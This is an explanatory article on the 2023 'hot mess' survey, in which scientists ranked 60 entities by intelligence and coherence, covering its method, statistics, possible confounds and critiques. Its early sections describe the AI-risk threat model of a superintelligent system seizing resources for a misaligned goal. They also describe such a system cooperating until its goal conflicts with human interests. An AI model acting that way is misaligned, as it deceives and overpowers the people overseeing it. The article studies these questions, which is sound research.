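# Do human ratings of intelligence and coherence measure how consistently an entity pursues its goals? The 2023 hot mess survey

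## What is the hot mess survey, and what would it mean for its ratings to be confounded?

The hot mess survey is a small study of how people judge intelligence and coherence. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, published it in March 2023 in a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Scientists he knew ranked 60 entities: organisms, well-known people, organizations and machine learning models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, which means roughly how far an entity's behavior serves one consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein took this as evidence that smarter agents, including future AI systems, behave less consistently. Whether the rankings support that conclusion depends on what the coherence ranks measure.

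### The argument about AI risk

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Sohl-Dickstein sketches the usual argument that misalignment leads to catastrophe in four steps. First, AI models will become as intelligent as the smartest humans. Second, further improvement will make them superintelligent, far more intelligent than any person or institution. Third, superintelligent machines will be extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal they have. Fourth, the outcome will therefore be disastrous if that goal is even slightly wrong. In a common example, the owner of a paperclip company tells a very powerful system to maximize production, and the system overthrows governments as it covers the Earth with paperclip factories.

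The third step requires consistent goals as well as intelligence. A system that pursued paperclips on Monday and lost interest on Tuesday would not conquer anything for the sake of paperclips. The usual way to make this strong notion of having a goal precise is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Suppose a commuter scores a train ride at 6, a clear drive at 8 and a drive that ends in a traffic jam at 2. If the chance of a jam is one half, driving is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the commuter takes the train. If the chance drops to a quarter, driving is worth 6.5, and the commuter drives. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*), and a utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest sum.

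Some patterns of choice fit no utility function. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because apples would have to score higher than themselves.

Grace also explains that maximization matters to the argument about risk because a utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over the outcome, which in the limit means all available resources. For example, if one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, they could settle on red cubes, but they still end up in conflict if each project might fail for lack of energy. A system that only tends to bring about some outcome in familiar circumstances, which Grace calls a pseudo-agent,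 has no such drive. Since full maximization is computationally intractable, every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree. She pictures a range with a thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also works the windows further along, and, near the far end, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research and building a mining empire. She thinks humans may not be very far along this range, but are far enough to be alarming.

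Coherence arguments give one reason to expect a smart system to move toward the far end. In 2021, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, restated them as the claim that whatever you care about, you do best by attaching consistent values to outcomes and maximizing the expected total. An agent that sees this has a motive to make its own preferences consistent. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure but doubts that it reliably leads to any particular result. Her fruit-lover might notice that it treats oranges inconsistently and decide to value them the same as pears. It would then prefer apples to bananas, value bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefer pears to apples, so its preferences would still be circular.

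### Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis and his inference

Sohl-Dickstein questions whether a superintelligent AI would also be what he calls supercoherent, meaning that it behaves much more coherently than any human or human institution. He gives three reasons. First, humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue shifting, incompatible aims and sabotage themselves. Second, when large language models misbehave, they almost never seem to be following some other clear goal; their behavior is poorly conceived and changes with small details of the prompt or with the random seed. Third, complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so making all of a system's behavior serve one objective should become harder as the system gets smarter. He adds that training a model toward a well-defined objective does not guarantee coherence, because people then use the model in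 situations where that objective no longer applies.

From this he drew the hot mess hypothesis: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." The hypothesis is about goal-consistency, the degree to which an entity's behavior serves a stable and compatible set of goals. Someone who saves for a house all month and gambles the money away on the last Friday has little goal-consistency, even if they save and gamble cleverly. In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restates the idea in terms of bias and variance. A taxi driver who takes every passenger to the same wrong hotel shows bias, while one who ends up somewhere different each night shows variance. In the familiar story of misalignment, a superintelligent AI fails like the first driver, but the hot mess hypothesis predicts that it will fail like the second.

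To test this, he had five people rank the 60 entities by intelligence and six others rank them by coherence. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organizations and machine learning models), entities with a higher average intelligence rank tended to have a lower average coherence rank. He called the study a pilot and its results suggestive.

His conclusions about AI were bolder than that description. He thought that building very capable AI was unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, and that people should worry less about existential risk from errors in value alignment. He instead expected failures that resemble industrial accidents or misinformation, and thought they would give more warning. A subtly misaligned, supercoherent system might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas an incoherent one would be visibly incoherent throughout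 its development. He acknowledged that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently intelligent entity might examine its own behavior and make itself more consistent. He wrote that it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), with Sohl-Dickstein as the last author, presented the survey again in *The Hot Mess of AI*, alongside new experiments on AI models. In a summary of the paper, they word the survey's finding more carefully, writing that people "subjectively judged" smarter entities to be less coherent. They present their overall results as one piece of evidence that AI failures may look like industrial accidents, but warn that an AI could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers had trained into it.

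The wider dispute is also unresolved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that the case for AI catastrophe contains a "hidden assumption" that AI will have a single, coherent, narrow goal. A participant in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that people have argued carefully for this claim rather than assuming it.

### Harm without coherence

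The main objection to Sohl-Dickstein's inference is that an agent can do enormous harm without being coherent, and it does not dispute the ratings. The essayist gwern and the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco both raised it in their replies. Gwern rewrote the post from the point of view of an amoeba, which reasons that humans are less coherent than amoebas and so pose little threat to them. Yet people kill huge numbers of amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, mostly without noticing, because they are so much more powerful. Falling coherence would be reassuring, gwern argued, only if someone showed that it falls fast enough to cancel the growth in power, and nobody has said how to measure either. Langosco proposed asking how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings. People may be a mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly come about by accident,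 and a system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is a mess. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, considers gwern's reply a sufficient refutation. He adds that if the survey shows anything of interest, it is that coherence as the raters understood it has nothing to do with an agent's ability to harm others.

Gwern's version of the argument is cruder than the original. Sohl-Dickstein does not claim that only coherent agents are dangerous, and he lists accidents among the risks. But he does tell readers to worry less about existential catastrophe, and that advice depends on a link between coherence and danger that the survey did not examine. His own caveats raise a problem for this link. He suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently.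 An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently would have an effectiveness of 8, while a smarter one with a capability of 100 that applies only 20 percent coherently would have an effectiveness of 20. The smarter entity is a quarter as coherent but more than twice as effective. Sohl-Dickstein answers that researchers can and should measure effective capability directly. Until they do, they could learn little from even perfectly accurate coherence ratings about how much damage a smarter system could do.

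The ratings would still give some information about the form an entity's failures take, and so about what to watch for. It is therefore worth knowing whether they are accurate.

### What a rating can pick up besides goal-consistency

Nobody can directly measure how consistently an entity pursues its goals, so the survey uses a coherence rating as a proxy. This is the rank people give an entity when asked how coherent it is. The intelligence rating is likewise a proxy for ability. A proxy can fail to match the property it stands for, and a school example shows how.

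Suppose several teachers mark the same handwritten essays for the quality of their arguments. The mark is the measure, and the quality of the argument is the property. The marks have high reliability if the teachers largely agree, and high validity if the marks follow the quality of the arguments. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since the teachers might agree closely because smudged ink annoys them all equally. If left-handed pupils smudge more, they will get lower marks than right-handed pupils whose arguments are just as good, and a researcher who compares marks with handedness will find a relationship that has nothing to do with reasoning. Smudging is then a confound, a third factor that both affects the measurement and is associated with the other variable. If smudges lowered marks but were equally common in both groups, or if left-handers smudged more but no teacher cared, smudging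 would not distort the comparison.

In the survey, the 60 entities correspond to the essays, and intelligence corresponds to handedness. Several things could play the part of the smudges, because a coherence rating comes at the end of a chain with four links.

The chain starts with all of the entity's behavior, including what nobody sees. The second step is what the rater knows of that behavior. A rater may have watched a few ants carry crumbs along a path. The same rater probably knows Elon Musk, who was on the list, from headlines and online posts, which show a small and unusual part of what he does. Press coverage that favors quarrels and reversals would make public figures and companies look erratic even if most of their conduct were steady.

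From this partial knowledge, the rater forms a model of what the entity is after and how it goes about it. For an ant, the model is just that it looks for food and brings it home. For a company, it might involve contracts, rivals and a ten-year plan, most of which an outsider has never heard of. When the model fails to explain an action, the rater has to decide whether the action was senseless or had a purpose that the model left out. Sohl-Dickstein himself wondered whether crows look less coherent than sea anemones only because people understand less of what crows do. Modeling difficulty here means how hard it is for a given observer to explain or predict an entity's behavior from goals.

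Last, the rater turns this mental model into a rank. To do so, the rater has to interpret the question, and two raters with the same picture of an ant could rank it differently because they understand "coherent" differently. The rater also needs some way to put an ant, a government and an image classifier in a single order.

A rough formula shows what a confound would do to the result. Suppose that

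coherence rating = *a* × goal-consistency − *b* × modeling difficulty + noise,

where *a* and *b* are positive and the noise is unrelated to intelligence. Covariance is a number that is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of the coherence rating with the intelligence rating is then *a* times the covariance of goal-consistency with the intelligence rating, minus *b* times the covariance of modeling difficulty with it. Set *a* and *b* to 1. If smarter entities are in truth slightly more goal-consistent (a covariance of 0.2) but also much harder to model (0.5), the survey will show 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Smarter entities would look less coherent while being more so. If the hot mess hypothesis is true, the same confound makes the trend look steeper than it is. So a confound would not refute the hypothesis. It would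 mean that the size of the observed trend, and even its direction, could come partly or wholly from the observers.

More raters would not help much. Averaging over many people reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of modeling difficulty if the raters all look at the entities from a similar distance. Sohl-Dickstein usefully gave the questions about intelligence and coherence to separate groups, so no rater's own theory of how the two are related could link the rankings. But separate groups don't protect against a property of the entities that affects both groups' ratings.

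A coherence rating might reflect how coherent an entity is, or only how well the observer understands it. Observers could give a low rank to a company whose departments undo one another's work, but also to a company with a single consistent plan that outsiders cannot see.

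## How was the survey run, what did it find, and how far did the raters agree?

Sohl-Dickstein ran the survey by email and chat with 14 scientists he knew. Four of them each wrote one list of things to rank. The lists covered well-known machine learning models of diverse capability, non-human organisms, well-known people of diverse intelligence, and institutions such as companies, governments and non-profits. Five raters then each sorted the full list by intelligence, and six others each sorted it by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also written the list of organisms, so the 14 people filled 15 roles.

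The entities had little in common. In a LessWrong thread that shares the post's title, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, gwern mentions ants, sloths, the US Congress, the Go program AlphaGo, and two models that process images, ResNet-18 and CLIP. The person who listed the humans did not want to name anyone as unusually stupid, so the people on the list range from roughly median intelligence upward. The same person also listed some fictional characters. Before anyone sorted the list, Sohl-Dickstein had decided to analyze these characters separately, because their traits might not be linked in the way real people's are. Their rankings were mostly noise. Some raters placed them among the humans, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence or put them with the organizations. Sohl-Dickstein left them out of the post.

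All the subjects had a PhD or were working toward one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both. Sohl-Dickstein hoped this made them unusually good judges of machine and biological intelligence, and Anthropic's summary of the 2026 follow-up paper calls them experts. But someone with that training can still know little about how consistently Congress or a sloth pursues its goals, and gwern doubted that any of them could say what ResNet-18's goals are.

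Each rater received the list and one question, about either coherence or intelligence. The intelligence question was about an entity's capability rather than how well it uses that capability. The covering message told raters to sort from low to high and not to overthink it. If they were unsure about an entity, they should put it somewhere and move on, since the task required them to "compare incomparables" and many of the choices would be impossible. This advice was practical, because ordering 60 entities settles 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairwise comparisons, and a rater who spent ten seconds on each would need almost five hours. But it also means that many of the ranks are first impressions. Sohl-Dickstein expected his volunteers to take care because they knew him, and they may well have done so, but even a careful rater has little basis for deciding whether an oak tree belongs above or below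 a corporation.

He took several steps to keep opinions about AI risk out of the results. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, he used other people's lists instead of choosing the entities himself, and he gave each rater only one of the two questions and asked them not to share it. He also shuffled the starting order separately for each rater, which turns any influence of that order into random error. People who sort a long list tend to leave some items near where they found them, so a shared starting order would have created a spurious correlation between the two sets of rankings.

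### Averaging the ranks

Each rater's list gives every entity a rank from 1 (lowest) to 60. Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's five intelligence ranks and, separately, its six coherence ranks. He drew an error bar around each average to show the standard error, which estimates how far the average would typically move if different raters of the same kind had done the sorting. The standard error is the standard deviation of the ranks divided by the square root of the number of raters. Suppose six raters put an ant at 55, 50, 58, 20, 45 and 60 for coherence. The average is 48. The standard deviation is about 14.8, mostly because one rater put the ant at 20, so the standard error is 14.8 / √6, or about 6 places.

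When Hägele and colleagues restated the survey in an appendix in 2026, they counted 15 subjects, although the post explains that there were 14. They also reversed the coherence ranks, so that the ant's 48 would become 13, and called the result "error-incoherence". Everywhere else in their paper, this term means the share of an AI model's error that comes from variance between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The ant's number is an average of raters' opinions and was not calculated from errors on repeated attempts at a task, but the shared name makes the survey look like another measurement of the quantity in the experiments.

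The paper describes the rankings as subjective, but it plots them in the same figure as the results from AI models. Its appendix mentions the standard errors but not how much the coherence raters disagreed. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM calls it "unserious" to report the survey as a separate line of evidence beside the experiments.

### Results by category

Sohl-Dickstein plotted the average intelligence and coherence ranks against each other and found a downward trend in all three categories, counting humans as living creatures. One reader who summarized the post called the trend strong for creatures and models and moderate for organizations.

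At the same estimated intelligence, the raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures, so the three categories do not lie along one line. Pooling categories that differ in this way can hide or even reverse the trend within them. For example, three models might have intelligence ranks of 5, 10 and 15 and coherence ranks of 30, 20 and 10, while three animals have intelligence ranks of 35, 40 and 45 and coherence ranks of 55, 45 and 35. Within each group, coherence falls as intelligence rises, and the correlation is −1. Across all six, the correlation is about +0.66, because the animals are both smarter and more coherent than the models. It therefore makes sense to look at each category separately, as Sohl-Dickstein did.

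To explain the offsets, he suggests that evolution may keep an increase in intelligence only when the animal uses it to survive and reproduce, which would make living things more coherent than models of equal intelligence. The internal rules of organizations may also direct many people toward one goal more consistently than any of them could manage alone. But he also suggests that the raters did not know how to compare such different things. At least one rater told him they had ranked every organization above every individual human in intelligence, because organizations consist of humans and the rater could think of no other way to compare the two. Since a single rule of thumb can move a whole category past another, the offsets between categories are weak evidence about organizations or evolution.

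For plots of a single category, Sohl-Dickstein re-ranked the entities within that category. If a rater had placed three models 3rd, 4th and 31st out of 60, the models became 1st, 2nd and 3rd. One commenter who had gone through the published data was unsure about this re-ranking because the raters had sorted all 60 entities together rather than in batches.

Ranking within a category is justified because it removes differences between raters that come only from where they placed entities in other categories. Suppose two raters agree that an ostrich is smarter than an ant and an ant is smarter than an oak, but one of them puts twenty companies between the ostrich and the ant. Their overall ranks for the ostrich differ by twenty places, even though they agree about living things. But ranking within a category also discards information. The rater who put one model at 31 and the others at 3 and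 4 thought it was far from the other two, and the new ranking spaces the three evenly. So the trends in the single-category plots reflect only the order of the entities, and their steepness doesn't measure how large the raters thought the differences were.

### Oddities in the data

Sohl-Dickstein published the anonymized rankings and his analysis code. The commenter who questioned the re-ranking found several other things in them that looked strange.

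In the plot of all the categories, the machine learning models appeared to have lower average intelligence ranks than everything else, including the oak tree and the ant. Only two of the five raters placed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, above the oak. The commenter thought most people who had used such models would disagree. The intelligence question was about capability, and GPT-3 is more capable than an oak by most tests, though a rater could defend ranking the oak higher by saying that producing fluent text is no sign of intelligence, or that an oak regulates itself and a text predictor does not.

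This placement does not affect the trend among the models, since it moves them all down together, but it makes models harder to compare with living creatures. If every model ranks below every creature in intelligence, no creature matches any model in estimated intelligence. Comparing their coherence "at the same intelligence" then requires extending one category's trend into a range where that category has no members.

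The human results matter more for the argument about AI. The post has no separate plot for people, although Sohl-Dickstein writes that the raters also judged smarter humans to be less coherent. When the commenter isolated the humans, the data gave the hypothesis little support. One possible reason is that the list contained nobody of unusually low intelligence. A correlation usually shrinks when the items cover only part of the range, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professional players than among the whole population. The commenter suggested another reason, that the relationship changes at higher levels of intelligence, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

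If there is little or no trend among the humans, the downward slope for living creatures must come from the other organisms and from the contrast between them and humans. Extending the trend to machines smarter than humans would then mean extrapolating from ants, sloths and humans, with no clear sign of the trend within the most intelligent group on the list.

One sheet of the data is labeled "alignment" where a reader would expect "coherence". The commenter mostly trusted that nothing had gone wrong, and the message template does contain the coherence question, so the label is probably left over from an earlier name.

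### What separate groups of raters rule out

If the same rater had answered both questions and believed that brilliant people are scatterbrained, the two rankings would have run in opposite directions, even if the rater knew nothing about how these people behaved. Personal quirks could also have made the rankings more alike. A rater who admired one company might have ranked it high on both lists.

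Separate groups prevent this. Think of each group's average rank for an entity as the sum of a part that all such raters share and a remainder that comes from the quirks of the particular people in the group:

intelligence rating = S₁ + e₁

coherence rating = S₂ + e₂

The covariance of the two ratings has four terms: cov(S₁, S₂), cov(S₁, e₂), cov(e₁, S₂) and cov(e₁, e₂). If one group answers both questions, e₁ and e₂ come from the same people, and cov(e₁, e₂) can be large. With separate groups, it is zero on average, because one person's private opinion of a company has no effect on a stranger's. The two middle terms are also zero on average, as long as individual quirks do not depend on what everyone else believes. That leaves cov(S₁, S₂), the relationship between the shared parts.

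But what the raters share includes mistakes as well as knowledge. If most people in their profession think that brilliant people are scatterbrained, the design does not stop that belief from affecting the results. The intelligence raters would rank a famous physicist high because they think she is brilliant, and the coherence raters would rank her low for the same reason. The two rankings can therefore diverge even if nobody answers both questions.

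The raters' agreement about intelligence makes this easier. Since the five intelligence raters ranked the entities similarly, the six coherence raters, who came from the same circle of scientists, would probably have ranked their intelligence in much the same way. Each therefore knew roughly how intelligent the others would think each entity was, and could have used that, deliberately or not, when judging coherence. Sohl-Dickstein warns that his subjects had homogeneous backgrounds, and that homogeneity does the most harm here. Raters from very different backgrounds would share fewer beliefs, so more of their errors would cancel.

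### How far the raters agreed

Sohl-Dickstein measured agreement by computing the rank correlation between every pair of raters who had answered the same question. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list reverses the other. The five intelligence raters form 10 pairs and the six coherence raters form 15. Raters ranked intelligence fairly similarly, even across different kinds of entity, but their coherence rankings often differed greatly.

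How much damage this does depends on how reliable the averages are, and the average of six discordant rankings can be more reliable than it sounds. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average from the number of raters *n* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of them:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For rankings, the formula follows from the variance of the averaged ranks. Every rater uses the numbers 1 to 60 once each, so every ranking has the same variance, about 300. When *n* rankings have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the averaged ranks is 300 × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The part of this variance that reflects what the raters have in common is 300 × *r*, and dividing that part by the total gives the formula.

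The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the average correlation was 0.2 among the six coherence raters and 0.7 among the five intelligence raters.

| | Coherence | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 6 | 5 |
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the averaged ranks | 100 | 228 |
| Part that the raters share | 60 | 210 |
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Typical standard error | 6.3 places | 4.2 places |

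Even with a correlation of 0.2 between individuals, 60 percent of the variation in the average coherence ranks would reflect a common view. The remaining 40 percent would be noise, which obscures any relationship between coherence and intelligence. If the noise in the two averages is independent, the observed correlation equals the correlation between the common views multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (the shares of variation that reflect a common view). Here that factor is √(0.60 × 0.92), or about 0.74. Correcting an observed correlation of −0.60 would therefore give −0.60 / 0.74, or about −0.81. The survey would approach this correlation as it added more raters of the same kind.

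Random disagreement weakens a correlation and on average does not create one, so the coherence raters' disagreement alone is not a good reason to dismiss the trend. Chance can still produce a correlation in a short list. Among 15 unrelated entities, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a value of −0.6 would be unusual but not extraordinary. Chance is a much less convincing explanation when the trend has the same direction in three separate categories.

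### Noise and shared bias

All this concerns noise, not a bias that the raters share. In the same hypothetical, every coherence rater might also put entities with complicated behavior 10 places lower than their goal-consistency warrants. With six raters, the typical standard error is 6.3 places. With 600 raters who agreed no better, it would drop to 0.63 places and the reliability would rise to 0.99, but the plot would still show the complicated entities 10 places too low, with tiny error bars.

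The error bars don't reflect the bias because they depend only on how far the raters differ from one another. If all six make the same mistake, it adds nothing to those differences and can even raise the reliability, as with the smudged ink that annoyed all the teachers.

The correction for unreliability does not help either. It estimates the correlation between the views shared within each group, whatever the source of those views. If the observed correlation of −0.60 came entirely from a shared habit of ranking complicated things low, the corrected figure of −0.81 would be a better estimate of that habit's effect, but it would not show whether complicated entities pursue their goals less consistently.

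Sohl-Dickstein argues that the result seems robust to the raters' disagreement because the error bars are smaller than the effect. This reasonably answers the worry about noise. If, for example, the smartest entities in a category ranked 30 places below the least smart for coherence, with error bars of 6 places, a new set of similar raters would be unlikely to eliminate the trend.

This answer is somewhat weaker than the plots suggest, though. With only six raters for coherence, the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.6 standard errors on either side of the average, so bars of 6 places correspond to an uncertainty of roughly 15 places for any single entity. The errors for different entities are also linked. A rater with an unusual idea of coherence might move every company up and every animal down, and these shifts do not cancel across the 60 entities as independent errors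 would.

Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the large disagreement should make readers suspicious of what the coherence question measures, and he thought the raters may have understood it differently. If they did, the disagreement was not random and the calculation above does not apply, because the Spearman-Brown formula treats each ranking as a noisy copy of one common view. An average correlation of 0.2 could also come from two camps of three raters, with a correlation of 0.5 between members of the same camp and 0 between members of different camps. Six of the 15 pairs would then have a correlation of 0.5 and the other nine 0, which averages 0.2.

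Suppose the first camp's average coherence ranking has a correlation of −0.8 with the intelligence ranking, and the second camp's has none. If the two camps' averages vary equally, combining them gives a correlation of −0.8 / √2, or about −0.57. Three raters would have found a strong trend and three none, but the combined result would look like a moderate trend that all six support. Whether smarter entities look less coherent would depend on what a rater takes "coherent" to mean.

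## What do the survey's two questions ask people to judge?

The raters could easily have understood "coherent" differently, because the prompt defined it in three ways. Sohl-Dickstein told them he was asking one question in several ways to make it less ambiguous. He asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior (the utility question), how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals (the goals question), and how far the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior" (the self-undermining question).

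Three invented agents show how the answers can differ. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. Ana brings up two children, runs a bakery and sings in a choir, and plans her week so that she rarely has to miss one for another. Ben enrolls in an evening course every January, drops it every February, and never changes how he goes about it. Suppose a rater considers only this behavior and answers the utility question by asking how short the utility function could be. The rater might rank the agents like this, with 1 for the most coherent:

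| | Utility question | Goals question | Self-undermining question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The thermostat needs only a function that scores temperatures near 20 degrees highest. Ben's function needs two clauses, one that rewards enrolling in January and one that rewards free evenings from February on. Ana's function is much longer because it has to specify the relative value of a batch of bread, a rehearsal and a child's bedtime. But Ana's goals are compatible apart from some competition for her time, whereas Ben wants both the course and the evenings it would take up. Ben also undoes his own work every year, which Ana and the thermostat never do.

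Ana is more intelligent than the thermostat and scores lower for coherence on the utility question, as the hot mess hypothesis predicts. On the self-undermining question, the two score the same.

Ben's habit is adapted from an example in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, where a commenter argues that the prompt conflates at least two ideas. The commenter expects both the utility question and the goals question to make most raters picture an agent that wants something specific and well defined. If they do, Ana would do badly on the goals question too, and the survey would mostly show that smarter agents can pursue more complicated and less closely related goals, which would not be surprising. The self-undermining question is about parts of an agent that push the world in opposite directions, such as Ben in January and Ben in February. An agent with very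 convoluted values could still do well on this question.

The word "fixed" causes another problem, because agents that learn also change what they value. If Ana sells the bakery and trains as a nurse, a simple fixed utility function explains her life less well than before, but she has not undermined herself.

Under the prompt's instructions, raters had to consider a machine learning model's downstream tasks, meaning the uses people make of it after training, and ignore the training itself. This excludes the training objective, the only one a rater could have looked up. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word of a text, but people use it to translate, summarize and write code. The rater has to decide which of these uses count and what the model would be optimizing in each.

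### Every agent maximizes some utility function

Without some restriction on the utility function, the utility question has the same answer for every entity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a short proof. Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy, the rule that fixes what it does after every possible history of the world. For any history *h* and action *a*, define

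U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, so over 100 steps it scores 100, the highest possible score. An agent that departed from the policy at seven of those steps would score 93. The original agent therefore maximizes U, whatever its policy is.

Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Each perfectly maximizes a utility function, but none is goal-directed as Grace (2021) uses the term in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, because none consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

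Even the fruit-lover with circular preferences maximizes a utility function if that function scores whole histories. She starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a pear and another to swap the pear for an orange, exchanges the orange for a banana, and pays a third penny to get an apple back. No utility function over individual fruits fits these preferences, but a function over histories can give a point to each swap at the moment she makes it, and her choices maximize that function perfectly.

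Shah explains that utility theory still constrains an agent that already has preferences over outcomes and faces uncertainty. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if the agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. But an observer who only watches what the agent does, and knows exactly what each action leads to, sees no gambles. The only remaining requirement is that the preferences not be circular, and the observer can always meet it by ranking the history that happened above those that did not. The survey's raters were in a similar position, since they had to infer preferences from behavior.

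Shah's target was the idea that a system's intelligence alone proves that it has goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. Grace argues against Shah's conclusion. Critics of the post have mostly accepted the proof but disputed its importance for AI. One objection is that training and evolution eliminate agents that waste energy going in circles, so real agents will mostly care about outcomes. That would give a rater a good reason to ignore functions that reward twitching for its own sake, but the prompt doesn't specify which functions to ignore.

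### When simplicity passes for coherence

A sufficiently complicated utility function can fit any entity's behavior perfectly, so a rater who wants different answers for different entities has to limit how complicated the function may be. The ratings then depend on that limit. Suppose the best ten-word description of an oak's aims predicts 95 percent of what the oak does, while the best ten-word description of a person's aims predicts 40 percent. With 1,000 words, the figure is 95 percent for both. A rater who allows ten words will find the oak far more coherent than the person, but one who allows 1,000 will find them equally coherent.

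The two raters would disagree even if each knew everything about oaks and people. So some of the coherence raters' disagreement may have come from setting different limits on how long a description could be. Most of them probably set a short limit, because they had to sort 60 entities without overthinking it and had no time for long descriptions. A shorter limit brings the coherence rating closer to a rating of simplicity.

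Sohl-Dickstein also treats simple mechanisms as coherent. One of his diagrams uses a thermostat as an example of a supercoherent but unintelligent machine. The raters did not see his hypothesis, but anyone who reads "utility function" as he did would tend to rank simple mechanisms as the most coherent. Physical objects fit that reading even better. One reader of the survey pointed out that a ball rolling downhill is well described as minimizing potential energy.

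Another reader thought that the rankings of animals and plants reflected how simple a model of each entity can be while still working well. The reader's example was an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty oak will not pull the lever, even though that would make getting water more likely. It still feels coherent, because a model of an oak is simpler than a model of a rat. A rat in the same box could learn to pull the lever, and would then be better than the oak at pursuing the goal. But it would also sniff, groom and try the corners, which a rater would need many more words to describe.

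The oak cannot pull a lever, so a third reader imagined a tree that could control the water by sending sap to a particular branch. The reader then looked up attempts to condition plants. Most had failed, and the few positive results seemed not to have replicated, so the reader guessed that even this tree would not learn to water itself.

The box also shows that a rater's answer depends on the situations they have in mind. In a forest, nearly everything an oak does serves its growth. A thermostat likewise keeps a room warm when mounted sensibly, but it will let the room freeze if a lamp heats its sensor. The prompt asks about "the entity's behavior" without saying where, so a rater who thinks only of the usual surroundings will credit simple mechanisms with a consistency they lose elsewhere.

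### Relative and absolute coherence

The raters may also have been judging something more interesting than simplicity. One participant in the 2026 discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks they had a meaningful property in mind, and would probably agree with most of their judgments. For example, the participant considers Google less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is more capable.

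In this sense, coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. The participant suggests calling this relative coherence, and calling the ability to put many things together at all absolute coherence. Suppose a firm of eight people finishes 9 projects a year and could finish 10 if two of them swapped jobs. Its relative coherence is 9 / 10 = 0.9. If a company of 100,000 people finishes 6,000 similar projects a year and could finish 10,000 if its departments stopped duplicating one another's work, its relative coherence is 0.6. But its absolute coherence is far higher than the small firm's, because it coordinates several hundred times as much work.

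Learning can also lower relative coherence. Someone who skims a mathematics textbook may be able to solve its exercises without seeing how the new theorems connect to anything else they know. They get better at mathematics, but their knowledge fits together less well. The participant also compares an adult with an infant, who can do only a few things, mostly to get fed or fall asleep.

These are plausible cases of an agent becoming more capable and less coherent, and they are the best reason to think the survey found something real. But they don't show that the raters were judging relative coherence, because the more coherent party in each case is also simpler. Google with fewer than ten employees was easier to describe than Google now, and an infant is easier to describe than an adult. If raters were judging simplicity, they might rank a band of four musicians who can't agree on what to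 play above a vast postal service that delivers nearly every letter on time through an elaborate system of depots. If they were judging relative coherence, they would rank the postal service higher.

Relative coherence also differs from goal-consistency. Another participant pointed out that an agent can only put in so much effort, and may get more of what it wants by working with its somewhat incoherent structures than by repairing them. For example, a company might let two teams build the same tool because merging them would cost more than the duplication. The teams then work together less well than they could, but leaving them separate serves the company's goals. The participant adds that an agent with unbounded aims has more reason to repair itself early, for the sake of later gains.

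The argument about AI risk depends mainly on absolute coherence, because it concerns how much a system can put toward a goal. If the raters judged relative coherence, and judged it well, the hot mess hypothesis could be true of relative coherence and still give little reassurance about what a smarter system could accomplish.

### Capability without competence

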